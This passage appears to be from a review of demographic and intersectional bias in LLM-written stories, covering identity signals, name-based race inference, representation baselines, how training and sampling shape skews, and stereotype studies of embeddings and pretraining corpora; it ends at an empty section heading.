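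The story scores depend on GPT-4's reading of the stories. GPT-4 answered 97% of the original questions correctly, but the passages they were about are much shorter than the stories. Models may also be worse at judging tone than at working out who did what. When Muthukumarana and colleagues had a recent OpenAI model rate pairs of bedtime stories for qualities such as warmth and ability, its agreement with human raters was between 0.18 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human raters agreed with one another much more.

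### Different signals of the same identity

Researchers who put an identity in the prompt have to choose how to signal it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters. They had three models answer American users' questions about health, salaries and the law, 14.8 million prompts in all. To signal that a user was Black or White, they added a first name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation with a user from that group. For Black users, they also tried rewriting the question in African American Vernacular English.

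For each question, the study measured how far a signal of group identity, such as a name, an explicit label or dialect, shifted the answer from the one given without any signal. It then correlated the shifts from different signals across questions. Different lists of names for the same group had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99. Names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84, while dialect correlated with the other signals at only 0.49.

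The shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, while the shifts for a single group correlated at 0.66 when the kind of signal differed. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the kind of signal matters more than the group. Some of its effect is probably due to format, since a note about the user or a long conversation changes the prompt whatever race it suggests. Subtracting the same no-signal answers from both sets of answers also raises the correlations.

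In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals showed statistically significant racial gaps in opposite directions. This result is easy to get, because one contradictory pair is enough and a sample this large can make tiny gaps significant. A more useful figure is how often a single signal contradicted the majority direction, which was 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

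Names rarely contradicted the majority, but they also produced very small gaps, perhaps partly because the models often did not connect the name with a race. When asked to guess the user's race from the whole prompt, GPT-5.2 identified users with distinctively Black names as Black in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 did so in 5% to 11%. With an explicit label, both did so in 99% of cases. Yet in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, four models identified the intended race of all 30 names when shown the names alone. Models can evidently link the names to a race but may not do so when answering a question about overtime pay. If an audit changes only the name and finds no gap, the name may therefore have been too weak a signal.

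Dialect showed the opposite problem, in that the open model OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from dialect but had larger racial gaps in response to it than either of the other models. The grammar or tone may have caused these gaps. The study used yes-or-no answers and salary figures instead of stories, although Tonneau and colleagues cite two studies of open-ended text with similar results. A finding about "Ms. Garcia" should therefore count only as a finding about that name until a study reproduces it with another signal of the same identity.

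### The case for counting names as probabilities

In an identity-free audit, the model writes the name and the researchers have to infer the person's group from it. The simplest method assigns each name to its most likely group, perhaps after dropping names for which that group's probability is below a threshold such as 90%. This method miscounts when groups share names. If 70 White people and 30 Black people have the same name, it counts 100 White people without a threshold, while the fractional counting that Shieh and colleagues used gives the correct totals.

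*Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) compared thresholds with fractional counting on 1.6 million US authors of scientific articles. Thresholds consistently undercounted Black authors and usually overcounted White ones. However, the study had no data on their actual race, so it measured these errors against the fractional counts. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) provides an independent check using Florida voters, who report their own race. Assigning each voter to the most likely group, based on surname and neighbourhood, overestimated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities reduced the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points.

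Hard labels also shrink the differences between groups. In the simplest case, with two groups,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₀)

where *e*₁ is the share of people labelled as members who are not, and *e*₀ is the share labelled as non-members who are. If these are 10% and 20%, a study will find only 70% of the true gap. The formula assumes that people of the same race in the same place have the same outcomes on average, whatever their names.

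Fiction doesn't fit this assumption, because a model can treat Latina characters called Maria differently from those called Sarah. More fundamentally, a fictional Maria's race is only what the text states or readers infer, whereas a real voter can report her own. Voter records show how many real Marias are Hispanic, but they don't measure how many readers would picture a Latina. In Chasalow and colleagues' study, a model asked to list Asian surnames included "Lee". Readers may well make the same association, although most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black.

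The probabilities also depend on where the data come from. Suppose a name is ten times as common among Hispanic people as among non-Hispanic people. Then 77% of people with that name will be Hispanic in a state that is 25% Hispanic, but 64% in a state that is 15% Hispanic. Kozlowski and colleagues advise against using first names for this reason. A widely used source, *Demographic aspects of first names*, draws on mortgage applications, and 82.6% of the people in it are White, compared with 66.1% in the census. Shieh and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Kozlowski study, used voter records instead.

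### The case against names

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that nobody should rely on name-based results without checking them against what people report about themselves. They cite Lockhart and others' study of nearly 20,000 authors, most of them in the United States. Name-based tools misclassified 55% to 75% of those who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean. An audit using such tools could therefore correctly identify most members of one minority but misclassify most members of another.

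Name-based methods often fail to identify members of some groups. Colonial governments forced many Indigenous people to take Western names. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets had the wrong race for over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, though names were only one of the ways those datasets assigned race. Kozlowski and colleagues left out Native Americans and people of two or more races because names gave too little information about them. Non-binary people have no typical set of names, and many Chinese names lose their association with a gender when written in the Latin alphabet. According to *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, accepting only high-confidence inferences disproportionately excludes people from Asian countries.

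Names also signal age and class. Distinctively Black first names became much more popular in the United States after the 1960s, especially in segregated neighbourhoods. An audit that relies on them will therefore pick out characters who seem younger and perhaps poorer, and will miss older Black characters with names like Robert. In Germany, people associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. *AgentFairBench* reports that human raters read its Black-coded names as lower-status 56% of the time, and that models made the same association more strongly. If a model writes a story in which Jamal has a low-paid job, an auditor cannot tell from the name alone whether the model was responding to race, class or both.

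These objections are strongest when researchers use a name to identify a real person. For a character in a story, the name may be all a reader has to go on, so it is reasonable to measure the name's usual associations. The evidence is therefore better for groups with distinctive names than for groups without them. In the mortgage data, for example, 93% of applicants named Juan are Hispanic. Researchers could also measure a name's associations directly by asking a panel of readers whom they picture.

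### One set of stories, four baselines

Even if every character's identity were certain, the representation ratio would still depend on the baseline. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about an American scientist who publishes an article, and 100 of the scientists are Hispanic. Kozlowski and colleagues estimate that Hispanic people make up 16.5% of the US population but 5.4% of scientific authors. Hispanic people would therefore be underrepresented in the stories relative to the population, but overrepresented relative to scientific authors.

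| Baseline | Hispanic share | Representation ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce (US scientific authors) | 5.4% | 1.85 | Over-represented |
| US population | 16.5% | 0.61 | Under-represented |
| Scientists in the training corpus | 10% | 1.00 | Match |
| Equal shares for four groups | 25% | 0.40 | Under-represented |

The workforce baseline shows whether the stories describe the profession as it is. It suits a company that wants realistic test users, but using it as a target for fiction assumes that stories should reproduce today's workforce, including the effects of past discrimination. The baseline can also contain measurement errors, as it does here, because the 5.4% is estimated from surnames.

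Comparing the stories with the population shows whether Hispanic scientists appear as often as they would if every group entered science at the same rate. Calling a shortfall a bias assumes that fiction should show this fairer distribution even while the real one is unequal. The case for that assumption is reasonable for children's books, but weaker for a story meant to show how few Hispanic scientists there are.

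Of the baselines, only the training corpus helps explain the cause of a skew, because comparing the output with it shows whether the model has reproduced, weakened or exaggerated a pattern in the text. Output that matches the corpus is not fair unless the corpus is. According to *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, English text mentions powerful combinations of race, gender and class far more often than subordinate ones, so a model that copied those frequencies exactly would still underrepresent many people.

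Researchers who use equal shares as the target check whether each group appears as often as the others. They assume that every group deserves the same attention, regardless of its size. Their result depends on how they define the groups, since splitting one of the four groups in two would lower the target from 25% to 20%.

Each combined identity needs its own baseline, because multiplying the shares of the separate groups can give the wrong figure. Suppose half the workers in a job are women and 20% are Hispanic. Multiplying the two gives an expected share of 10% for Hispanic women, but the real share could be 16%. A model that matched the real share would then appear to over-represent Hispanic women by a factor of 1.6, and auditors would attribute to the model an interaction that exists in the labor market.

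The subordination ratio treats an equal split as the norm. In stories where a scientist explains a discovery to a member of the public, a model that matched real demographics would give Hispanic characters a ratio of about 3, because Hispanic people make up 16.5% of the population but 5.4% of scientists. Maria's ratio of 37 in the school stories is much harder to explain by demographics, because star students and struggling ones sit in the same classrooms.

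## How patterns in text could become patterns in stories

Part of the common explanation for Maria's role, that the models learned it from their training text, is provable, and the rest is conjecture.

### What next-word training rewards

Take an invented corpus of 400 sentences, each of which names a mentor or a pupil:

| Opening | John | Maria | Share for Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mentor's name was" | 160 | 40 | 20% |
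| "The pupil's name was" | 60 | 140 | 70% |
| Both | 220 | 180 | 45% |

In pretraining, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives Maria a probability of *q* after "The pupil's name was", the average penalty for those names is

*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

This is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.76 at 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at exactly 0.7, Maria's share in the corpus. The result holds for any number of possible words. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) shows that the average penalty equals a constant plus a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the data's, and this measure is zero only when the two match.

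The relevant frequency is how often a word follows the particular words before it. A model that gave Maria her overall share of 45% after both openings would have an average penalty of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for a model that matched each row. Training therefore rewards the model for learning which name goes with which role, whether or not the link is a stereotype. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that models acquire stereotypes this way, learning them as frequent word combinations along with the rest of the language.

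The proof applies to a model that has reached the minimum, on openings that occur in the corpus. Real models only approach the minimum, and most story prompts don't occur in the corpus word for word. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) partly close this gap in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They prove that a model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy if and only if no adjustment of a certain kind would lower the penalty. They then assume that pretraining makes every such adjustment that is easy to learn. In their experiments on trivia and math questions, models without post-training were mostly well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning first.

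Unlike those questions, stories have no correct answers. It is a conjecture that the share of stories with a Latina pupil will match the share in comparable texts. Length is a further difficulty, because a model in training predicts each word from genuine text, but a model writing a story has to continue its own text. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), errors accumulate as the text grows.

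### How sampling changes a skew

Even a model that matches the corpus perfectly can produce stories more skewed than the corpus if the temperature is below 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two options, so Maria's 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or about 84/16, while an even split doesn't change.

Sharpening can also create an interaction on the percentage-point scale. Model A in the earlier example had no such interaction. If it chooses the role in a single draw, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the share who struggle from 20% to 6% for White men, from 30% to 16% for White women and from 40% to 31% for Latino men, but leaves it at 50% for Latinas. Adding the separate gaps now predicts 40% for Latinas, so there is an interaction of about 10 points even though the model hasn't changed. On the log-odds scale, the same temperature doubles any existing interaction.

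Sharpening acts on individual words, not groups, so it doesn't always favor the larger group. Suppose 60% of pupils have one of six equally common Latino names, and the other 40% are called John. At a temperature of 0.5, the Latino share falls to 27%, because each Latino name is rarer than John. A low temperature can therefore make a group disappear from stories just because its members have many different names.

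These results follow from arithmetic, but they assume that a single sampled word determines a character's gender or role. In a real story, several words can reveal it. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared four sampling settings, including temperatures of 1 and 0.7, on the open model OLMo 7B. The simple calculation predicts that a 70/30 split at temperature 1 should become 77/23 at 0.7. In the experiment, the settings hardly affected the gender balance in the pretrained model's output, but they made more difference after post-training.

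### Why text differs from the world

A model that matched its corpus would still not match the world, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes.

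Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons for reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things are mentioned in text and how often they occur. Writers leave out what readers already know, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should be as informative as necessary and no more. Writers also choose what they find interesting or important. "Brown hair" appears only about 1.6 times as often as "red hair" in the text, a much smaller ratio than in the population. Gordon and Van Durme also expected reporting bias to vary by genre. A tutoring story needs somebody who struggles, so a corpus of such stories will contain a larger share of failing students than a typical classroom does, and the writers choose which characters those are.

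Markedness, a closely related idea, concerns which identities writers name. The term comes from grammar, where "-s" marks an English plural and the singular has no ending. The linguist Linda Waugh applied it to social groups in 1982 and observed that American texts usually mention race only for people who aren't White. Cheng and colleagues cite later research in which models trained on web text equated being White with being American. If a model does this, a prompt for an "American star student" may already make a White character more likely.

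One consequence is that a group's share depends on whether the text names its identity. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones in the training data of an image generator. Apply those rates to 1,000 mechanics, 100 of them women (an invented number):

| Captions | Women | Men | Share of women |
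|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stated | 68 | 270 | 20% |
| Gender not stated | 32 | 630 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A model that learned from these captions could match the data perfectly and still depict only 5% of mechanics as women when the prompt didn't mention gender. In this example, women are rarer in the captions that don't mention gender because writers tend to point out when a mechanic is female.

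According to *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021), Shwartz and Choi found that the pretrained models of 2020 overestimated the likelihood of very rare actions and outcomes, and so exaggerated the reporting bias in their corpus. But *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models, including GPT-3, on the typical colors of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Counts of neighboring words therefore don't fully show what a large model has learned.

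### Which texts matter for a story prompt

If training matches conditional frequencies, the relevant texts for a story prompt are those that resemble the story. Thousands of news reports about Latina engineers in a corpus may have little influence on a short story about a struggling pupil. A researcher who compares the model's stories with the whole corpus could then conclude that the model exaggerates a bias when it has only copied the bias of one genre.

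Seshadri and colleagues showed how large this error can be. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make images for 62 occupations, and compared the share of women in them with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. They measured amplification as the increase in a share's distance from 50%, and left out occupations in which the majority gender changed. With randomly chosen captions, the average amplification was 12.6 percentage points.

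The researchers then made the comparison fairer. Using only captions that didn't state a gender reduced amplification to 8.7 points, and also choosing the captions most similar to the prompt reduced it to 4.4. When they used the captions themselves as prompts, amplification was 0.7 points. That is partly a result of the method, because 59.5% of the captions stated a gender and the generator nearly always followed it. For captions that didn't state one, amplification was 2.1 points.

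Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the choice of comparison. Some amplification remained after the researchers matched the captions, and it was still statistically significant for two of the four prompts. Stable Diffusion isn't trained to predict the next word, so these numbers don't apply to language models, but the problem with the comparison applies to them too.

Comparable texts are harder to choose for stories than for captions. The closest match for "a star student who mentors a struggling student" might be children's fiction, dialogues from language courses, or charity newsletters. It is unknown how much a model also draws on less similar texts. If a researcher keeps narrowing the comparison until the amplification disappears, that does not show that the model used the remaining texts.

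### Combinations with few examples

A corpus, like an audit, has fewer examples of combined groups. In this invented corpus of tutoring stories, there is plenty of text about White children and very little about Latinas:

| Group | Characters | Struggling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White boys | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| White girls | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Latino boys | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Latina girls | 4 | 3 | 75% |

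The penalty is still lowest if the model matches every row, which means portraying 75% of Latina characters as struggling. That share includes a 25-point interaction, as in Model B. But it comes from only four characters, a sample statistically compatible with any rate from 19% to 99%.

Alternatively, the model could generalize from the other three groups. Combining the effects of being a girl and being Latino on the log-odds scale predicts 53% for Latinas. Learning the exact 75% instead would reduce the average penalty by only 0.0005 per character, compared with 0.13 for learning who is a mentor and who is a pupil in the first corpus. Training would therefore put very little pressure on the model to learn anything specific to Latinas. A model that generalizes would treat Latinas roughly as the separate biases predict and show almost no intersectional bias in the strict sense.

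A few texts could also have an outsized effect. If 20 websites copy one of the three stories about a struggling Latina, and nobody removes the duplicates, the share rises from 75% to 96%. The mathematics doesn't determine which route a real model takes. That probably depends on the model's size, how often it is trained on each text, and how similar the texts about different groups are.

The name "Maria" conveys both a gender and, for many American readers, an ethnicity. A model can therefore learn associations with "Maria" directly, without combining separate associations with girls and with Latinos. Models may learn stereotypes specific to a group more easily when the group has distinctive, common names than when a text can identify it only with a phrase such as "a Pacific Islander woman". This is also a conjecture, but it fits the scarcity of Pacific Islanders in the 2023 stories.

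### Post-training, prompts and favorite names

Post-training is the main rival to the corpus explanation. When people rate a model's answers, they tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. Its effect can be derived under a common training objective, in which the model maximizes its reward minus β times its divergence from the earlier model. The solution is

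new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

If typicality adds α × ln(old probability) to the reward, the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, so a 70/30 split between two stories that differ only in a name becomes 84/16, as it does at a temperature of 0.5. But this change is part of the model, so sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't undo it. Training on example answers doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can make outputs too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

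Post-training can also change the patterns in stories. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* that ten models overrepresented female characters across occupations, and suggested post-training as the likely cause. Even so, the differences in gender balance between occupations followed human stereotypes more closely than labor statistics.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 write about workers of unstated gender at four points in its training. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times the pretrained model's after training on example answers, 2.8 times after preference training and 3.1 times at the end. The example answers don't obviously explain the first increase, because they contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associate the tested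 occupations with men.

But the pretrained model can't follow instructions, so the researchers worded its prompt differently, which could partly explain the first increase. The later increases don't have this problem, but their margins of error overlap so much that the steady rise may be due to chance.

The wording of a prompt may therefore itself be a cause. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), models mostly wrote about men, but adding a stereotypically feminine trait to the prompt reduced the imbalance, and adding two reduced it further. The contrast implied by "American" could affect the tutoring stories in a similar way. This explanation overlaps with the corpus explanation, since a model must have learned somewhere what a word implies. The difference is whether Maria would still struggle if the prompt contained no such cue.

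The last rival explanation is that models overuse a few names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models simply to write or tell a story, 20,000 times in all. Of the stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. More than half featured a lighthouse, and 26.5% included the name Elias. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with about 3 in recent novels and 4 in the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data. Amateur stories written from prompts, which are a closer comparison, had rates similar to the novels.

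Simple frequency matching can't account for a 600-fold difference. The name Elias was more common in the fiction used for OLMo 3's post-training, at 53 per million words, but still far below its rate in the output. Of the 78,958 stories in that data, 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that this small set had a disproportionate influence on the model's stories. Nobody retrained the model without those stories to see whether the name disappeared, so *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) goes too far when it describes the result as tracing the pattern to its source documents.

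Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied 20 models in four languages and measured how often two randomly chosen characters share a name. Without countermeasures, the average was 7.3%. Telling models to avoid the overused names mostly made them overuse others, and more than halved the share of names that real people have. If Maria is simply the default name for a Latina character, banning it might produce thousands of struggling characters named Elena instead. Overuse of certain names could explain why so many characters are named Maria, but not why they struggle, which requires a link between the name and the role.

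### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about what happens when one thing changes and the rest stay the same:

| Explanation | Change the corpus and retrain | Compare training stages | Change the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus frequencies | The skew follows the change in similar texts | The skew is present after pretraining | The skew follows the texts that resemble the new prompt |
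| Post-training | The skew changes little if post-training stays the same | The skew appears or shifts after pretraining | The skew survives neutral rewording |
| Prompt wording | The skew remains while the cue still has the same meaning | Every stage shows the skew when given the same cue | The skew disappears when the cue does |
| Favorite names | Counts jump if a different name becomes the favorite | Names become less varied at the stage that creates the favorites | Banning a name brings in a substitute |

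Changing the corpus is the most informative test, because a skew already present after pretraining could still depend on the prompt. It is also the most expensive, because it means training a model again. The changed texts also have to be similar enough to the stories.

For intersections, the test can be more specific. Adding four stories about Latina star students to the invented tutoring corpus would lower the share of Latinas who struggle from 75% to 37.5%. Adding four about White boys who excel would lower the White boys' share only from 20% to 19.8%. A model that matches the frequencies for each combination should therefore respond strongly to a few new stories about Latinas, but one that generalizes from the separate groups should hardly respond to them and should change more with large numbers of new stories about Latino boys or White girls.

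## Studies that measure the training text

If models learn stereotypes from text, the stereotypes must be in the text. Researchers have looked for them in web pages rather than in model-written stories. Some use word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector based on the words that appear near it in a corpus. Others count documents and sentences in the corpora that developers use for pretraining.

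### How word embeddings work

A word embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers that reflects which other words occur near a given word. The GloVe method counts how often each pair of words appears close together in a corpus, then adjusts the numbers until they reproduce these counts as closely as possible. Words with similar neighbors get similar lists. The lists for "nurse" and "she" can therefore be similar even if the two words rarely share a sentence, as long as both often appear near words like "her" and "mother".

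The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each word has only one list, which mixes all its uses. The list for "black" combines its uses for people, coffee and paint, in both news reports and children's stories.

### Traits and jobs by gender, race and class

In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, the psychologist Tessa Charlesworth and three colleagues (2024) used GloVe embeddings based on 840 billion words from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in most pretraining corpora. They chose 100 traits, half of them positive and half negative, and a list of words for each group, such as "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent". They then gave each trait a score for race:

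race score = average similarity to words for White people − average similarity to words for Black people

They calculated scores for gender and class in the same way and plotted the traits with one score on each axis, so that each quadrant represents a combination such as White men. In an invented example, "honest" has an average similarity of 0.31 to words for White people, 0.28 to words for Black people, 0.35 to words for men and 0.33 to words for women. Both differences are positive, so "honest" counts as a trait of White men, no matter how small they are. Finally, they counted the traits in each quadrant and compared their qualities.

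The researchers repeated the analysis with other embeddings, including some from BERT, a 2018 language model that gives a word different numbers in different sentences. These are the shares of traits for three of the six versions:

| Group | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, Wikipedia | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 26% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 61% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 7% |
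| Black women | 5% | 23% | 6% |

These are shares of a list of traits, so they do not show how often English text mentions each group. They also vary with the embeddings used. The White quadrants together hold between 64% and 91% of the traits in all six versions. Men hold most of the traits in the three versions with a single embedding per word, but only about a third in the three that use BERT. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that BERT may give more weight to unexpected combinations, such as rich women.

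The main result shows almost no interaction between race and gender. In the Common Crawl embeddings, 89% of traits are on the White side and 65% on the male side. Multiplying the two gives 58% for White men, close to the actual 59%. A tiny margin is also enough to place a trait, so dozens could move at once if trait words were generally slightly closer to words for White people. When the researchers rescaled the scores to remove such general differences, the quadrants held similar numbers of traits.

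They used the rescaled scores to compare how positive the traits were:

| Group | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| White | 78% positive | 26% positive |
| Black | 69% positive | 21% positive |
| Men | 70% positive | 28% positive |
| Women | 78% positive | 18% positive |

Class matters far more than race or gender here. When groups are defined only by race and gender, the share of positive traits varies much less, from 43% for Black men to 56% for White men, with Black women at 48% and White women at 50%. Charlesworth and colleagues describe a halo effect that grows when powerful identities combine, but rich women have more positive traits than rich men. Adding the separate class and gender gaps would predict 36% for poor women, but their actual figure is 18%. This interaction could easily be due to chance, because each quadrant has only about 25 traits and a single trait changes a percentage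 by four points. Ratings of warmth, competence and dominance follow almost the same pattern as positivity, so they add little evidence.

### How well the procedure matches real jobs

No data can show whether rich people really are more honest, so the researchers validated the procedure on 143 occupations, using 2022 US labor statistics. They counted an occupation as White if the White share of its workers exceeded the Black share by more than 50 percentage points.

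| Group | Jobs in the embeddings | Jobs in the labor data |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 48% |
| White women | 20% | 37% |
| Black men | 12% | 10% |
| Black women | 9% | 5% |

The study treats the lack of a significant difference between the two distributions (p = 0.06) as a sign of accuracy. This is weak evidence that the distributions match, especially since the procedure assigns White women little more than half of the jobs they hold.

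The results for individual jobs are better than Charlesworth and colleagues suggest. The procedure put 57% of jobs in the right quadrant for gender and race, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class. They report that these rates do not differ from chance, but they seem to have used a chance level of 50%, although there are four quadrants. Random assignment with the same quadrant sizes would have put about 37%, 27% and 37% of jobs in the right quadrant.

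Many of the errors involved jobs near a dividing line, such as judges and accountants, which the embeddings placed with White men although women make up 55% to 59% of the workers in such jobs. The procedure was right about 70% of the time for clear-cut jobs, such as those where fewer than 30% or more than 70% of workers are women. The reported statistics imply that only 27 to 42 jobs met these criteria, depending on the comparison. The embeddings therefore contain real information about who does which job, but with many errors.

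### Words that fit only the combination

This procedure scores race and gender separately, so it cannot find a trait that people associate with Black women but not with Black people or women in general. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, looked for such traits in the same GloVe embeddings. They represented each combined group by common first names and measured, in standard deviations, how much closer a word was to one group's names than to another's.

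To find words associated with Black women, they compared Black women's names with those of groups such as Black men, White women and White men, and kept every word that passed a threshold in at least one comparison. They then removed words that also distinguished women from men or Black people from White people. They call the remaining words emergent biases because the associations appear only at the intersection of race and gender.

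They tested the method on 98 words, most of them from an earlier survey in which people listed stereotypes of each group. According to the survey, the emergent words for Black women include "aggressive", "confident" and "unfeminine", and those for Mexican American women include "feisty", "curvy" and "maids". Guo and Caliskan report accuracies far above the "random" rates of 6% to 14%. But those rates are simply the shares of the 98 words that belong to each category. A method that rejected every word would have done better on accuracy:

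| Stereotypes to find | Words, out of 98 | Accuracy | Accuracy if every word is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, all | 14 | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Black women, emergent | 9 | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Mexican American women, all | 13 | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Mexican American women, emergent | 6 | 65.3% | 93.9% |

Rejecting every word would find no stereotypes. Accuracy is a poor measure when so few words are correct, and it would be better to report how many of the nine emergent words the method found and how many others it flagged by mistake. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same 98 words, which tends to make the results look better than they are. The survey shows that people hold stereotypes specific to these combinations, but the accuracies are not good evidence that web text contains them.

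### African American Language in pretraining corpora

Corpora also differ in whose language they contain. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. Many but not all African Americans speak this variety, as do some other people. The researchers used a classifier built from tweets and census data on the areas the tweets came from.

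The classifier labelled 0.12% of documents in the Dolma corpus as African American Language, 0.07% in C4 (a filtered 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl) and 0.007% in RedPajama. The lowest share was 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that look educational. Deas and colleagues conclude that the variety is underrepresented relative to US demographics. Population is a rough baseline, though, because its speakers may not use the variety on most web pages.

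Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 texts. They agreed with the classifier less often when it gave a higher probability. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of texts with a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. After weighting each band by its size, an estimated 42% or so of the texts with a probability above 50% were genuine matches. The study did not measure how many genuine texts the classifier missed, so the true share could be lower or higher than reported.

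The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with genuine features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these texts looked machine-generated, and others were written by companies imitating the style, one of which told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of the documents that the classifier found in C4 shared an eight-token sequence with hip-hop lyrics, which are authentic writing but differ from everyday speech.

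The claim that many of the texts reinforce stereotypes has weaker support. The annotators judged 24.5% of the C4 texts stereotypical, but they agreed no more often than chance (a kappa of −0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). They judged 28.9% inappropriate for a model to generate, with only slightly better agreement (a kappa of 0.19).

### How web pages describe the groups they name

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines what sentences in Common Crawl convey about different groups. The researchers searched over 3 million English documents for 97 keywords for traits such as race, nationality, religion and disability. Keywords alone produce many false matches, since "Asian" can describe a cuisine as well as a visitor, and "blind" can describe a date. The researchers therefore had a large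 language model label examples and trained a smaller, faster model on them to recognize when a keyword refers to a person. The two models agreed with each other about as well as human annotators did.

A second classifier labelled each sentence's regard for the group, meaning whether it portrays the group positively, negatively or neutrally. The researchers also trained this classifier on a language model's labels and tested it mainly against such labels, so its high scores show agreement with the models more than with people.

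For each group, the researchers then ranked words by the smaller of two ratios. The first is the share of sentences about the group that contain the word, divided by the average share for comparable groups. The second is the share of sentences containing both the word and the group that have a given kind of regard, such as negative, divided by the average share for the three kinds. That average is always one-third, so the second ratio cannot exceed 3. Suppose "supremacist" is five times as common in sentences about white people as in sentences about the average comparable group, and 80% of the sentences about white people that contain it are negative. The ratios are 5 and 2.4, so the word's score is 2.4.

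This ranking is more informative than co-occurrence counts alone. The words most specific to "Arab" are mainly names such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian", but adding regard brings up "terrorist" on the negative side and "generosity" on the positive side. For "Mexican", the negative words include "drug" and "illegal", and the positive ones include "vibrant", which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also used to describe Latina women. The study examines traits only one at a time, so it cannot show whether "vibrant" appears more often with Mexican women than with Mexican men in Common Crawl.

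Among racial groups, white people had the highest share of negative sentences, at over 20%. Because of reporting bias, the sentences that call someone white are an unusual sample, which probably includes many reports of racist attacks. The high share therefore does not mean that web pages are especially hostile to white people.

To test a remedy, Udagawa and colleagues removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. "Supremacist" fell to 19% of its previous frequency in sentences about white people, and "terrorist" to 46% in sentences about Arabs. These drops mostly follow from deleting sentences that contain these words. The method could also remove text worth keeping. The top negative words for Black people include "breathe", "shot" and "misconduct", which probably come partly from reports of police killings. The researchers did not train a model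 on the rebalanced text because of the cost.

### What filters remove

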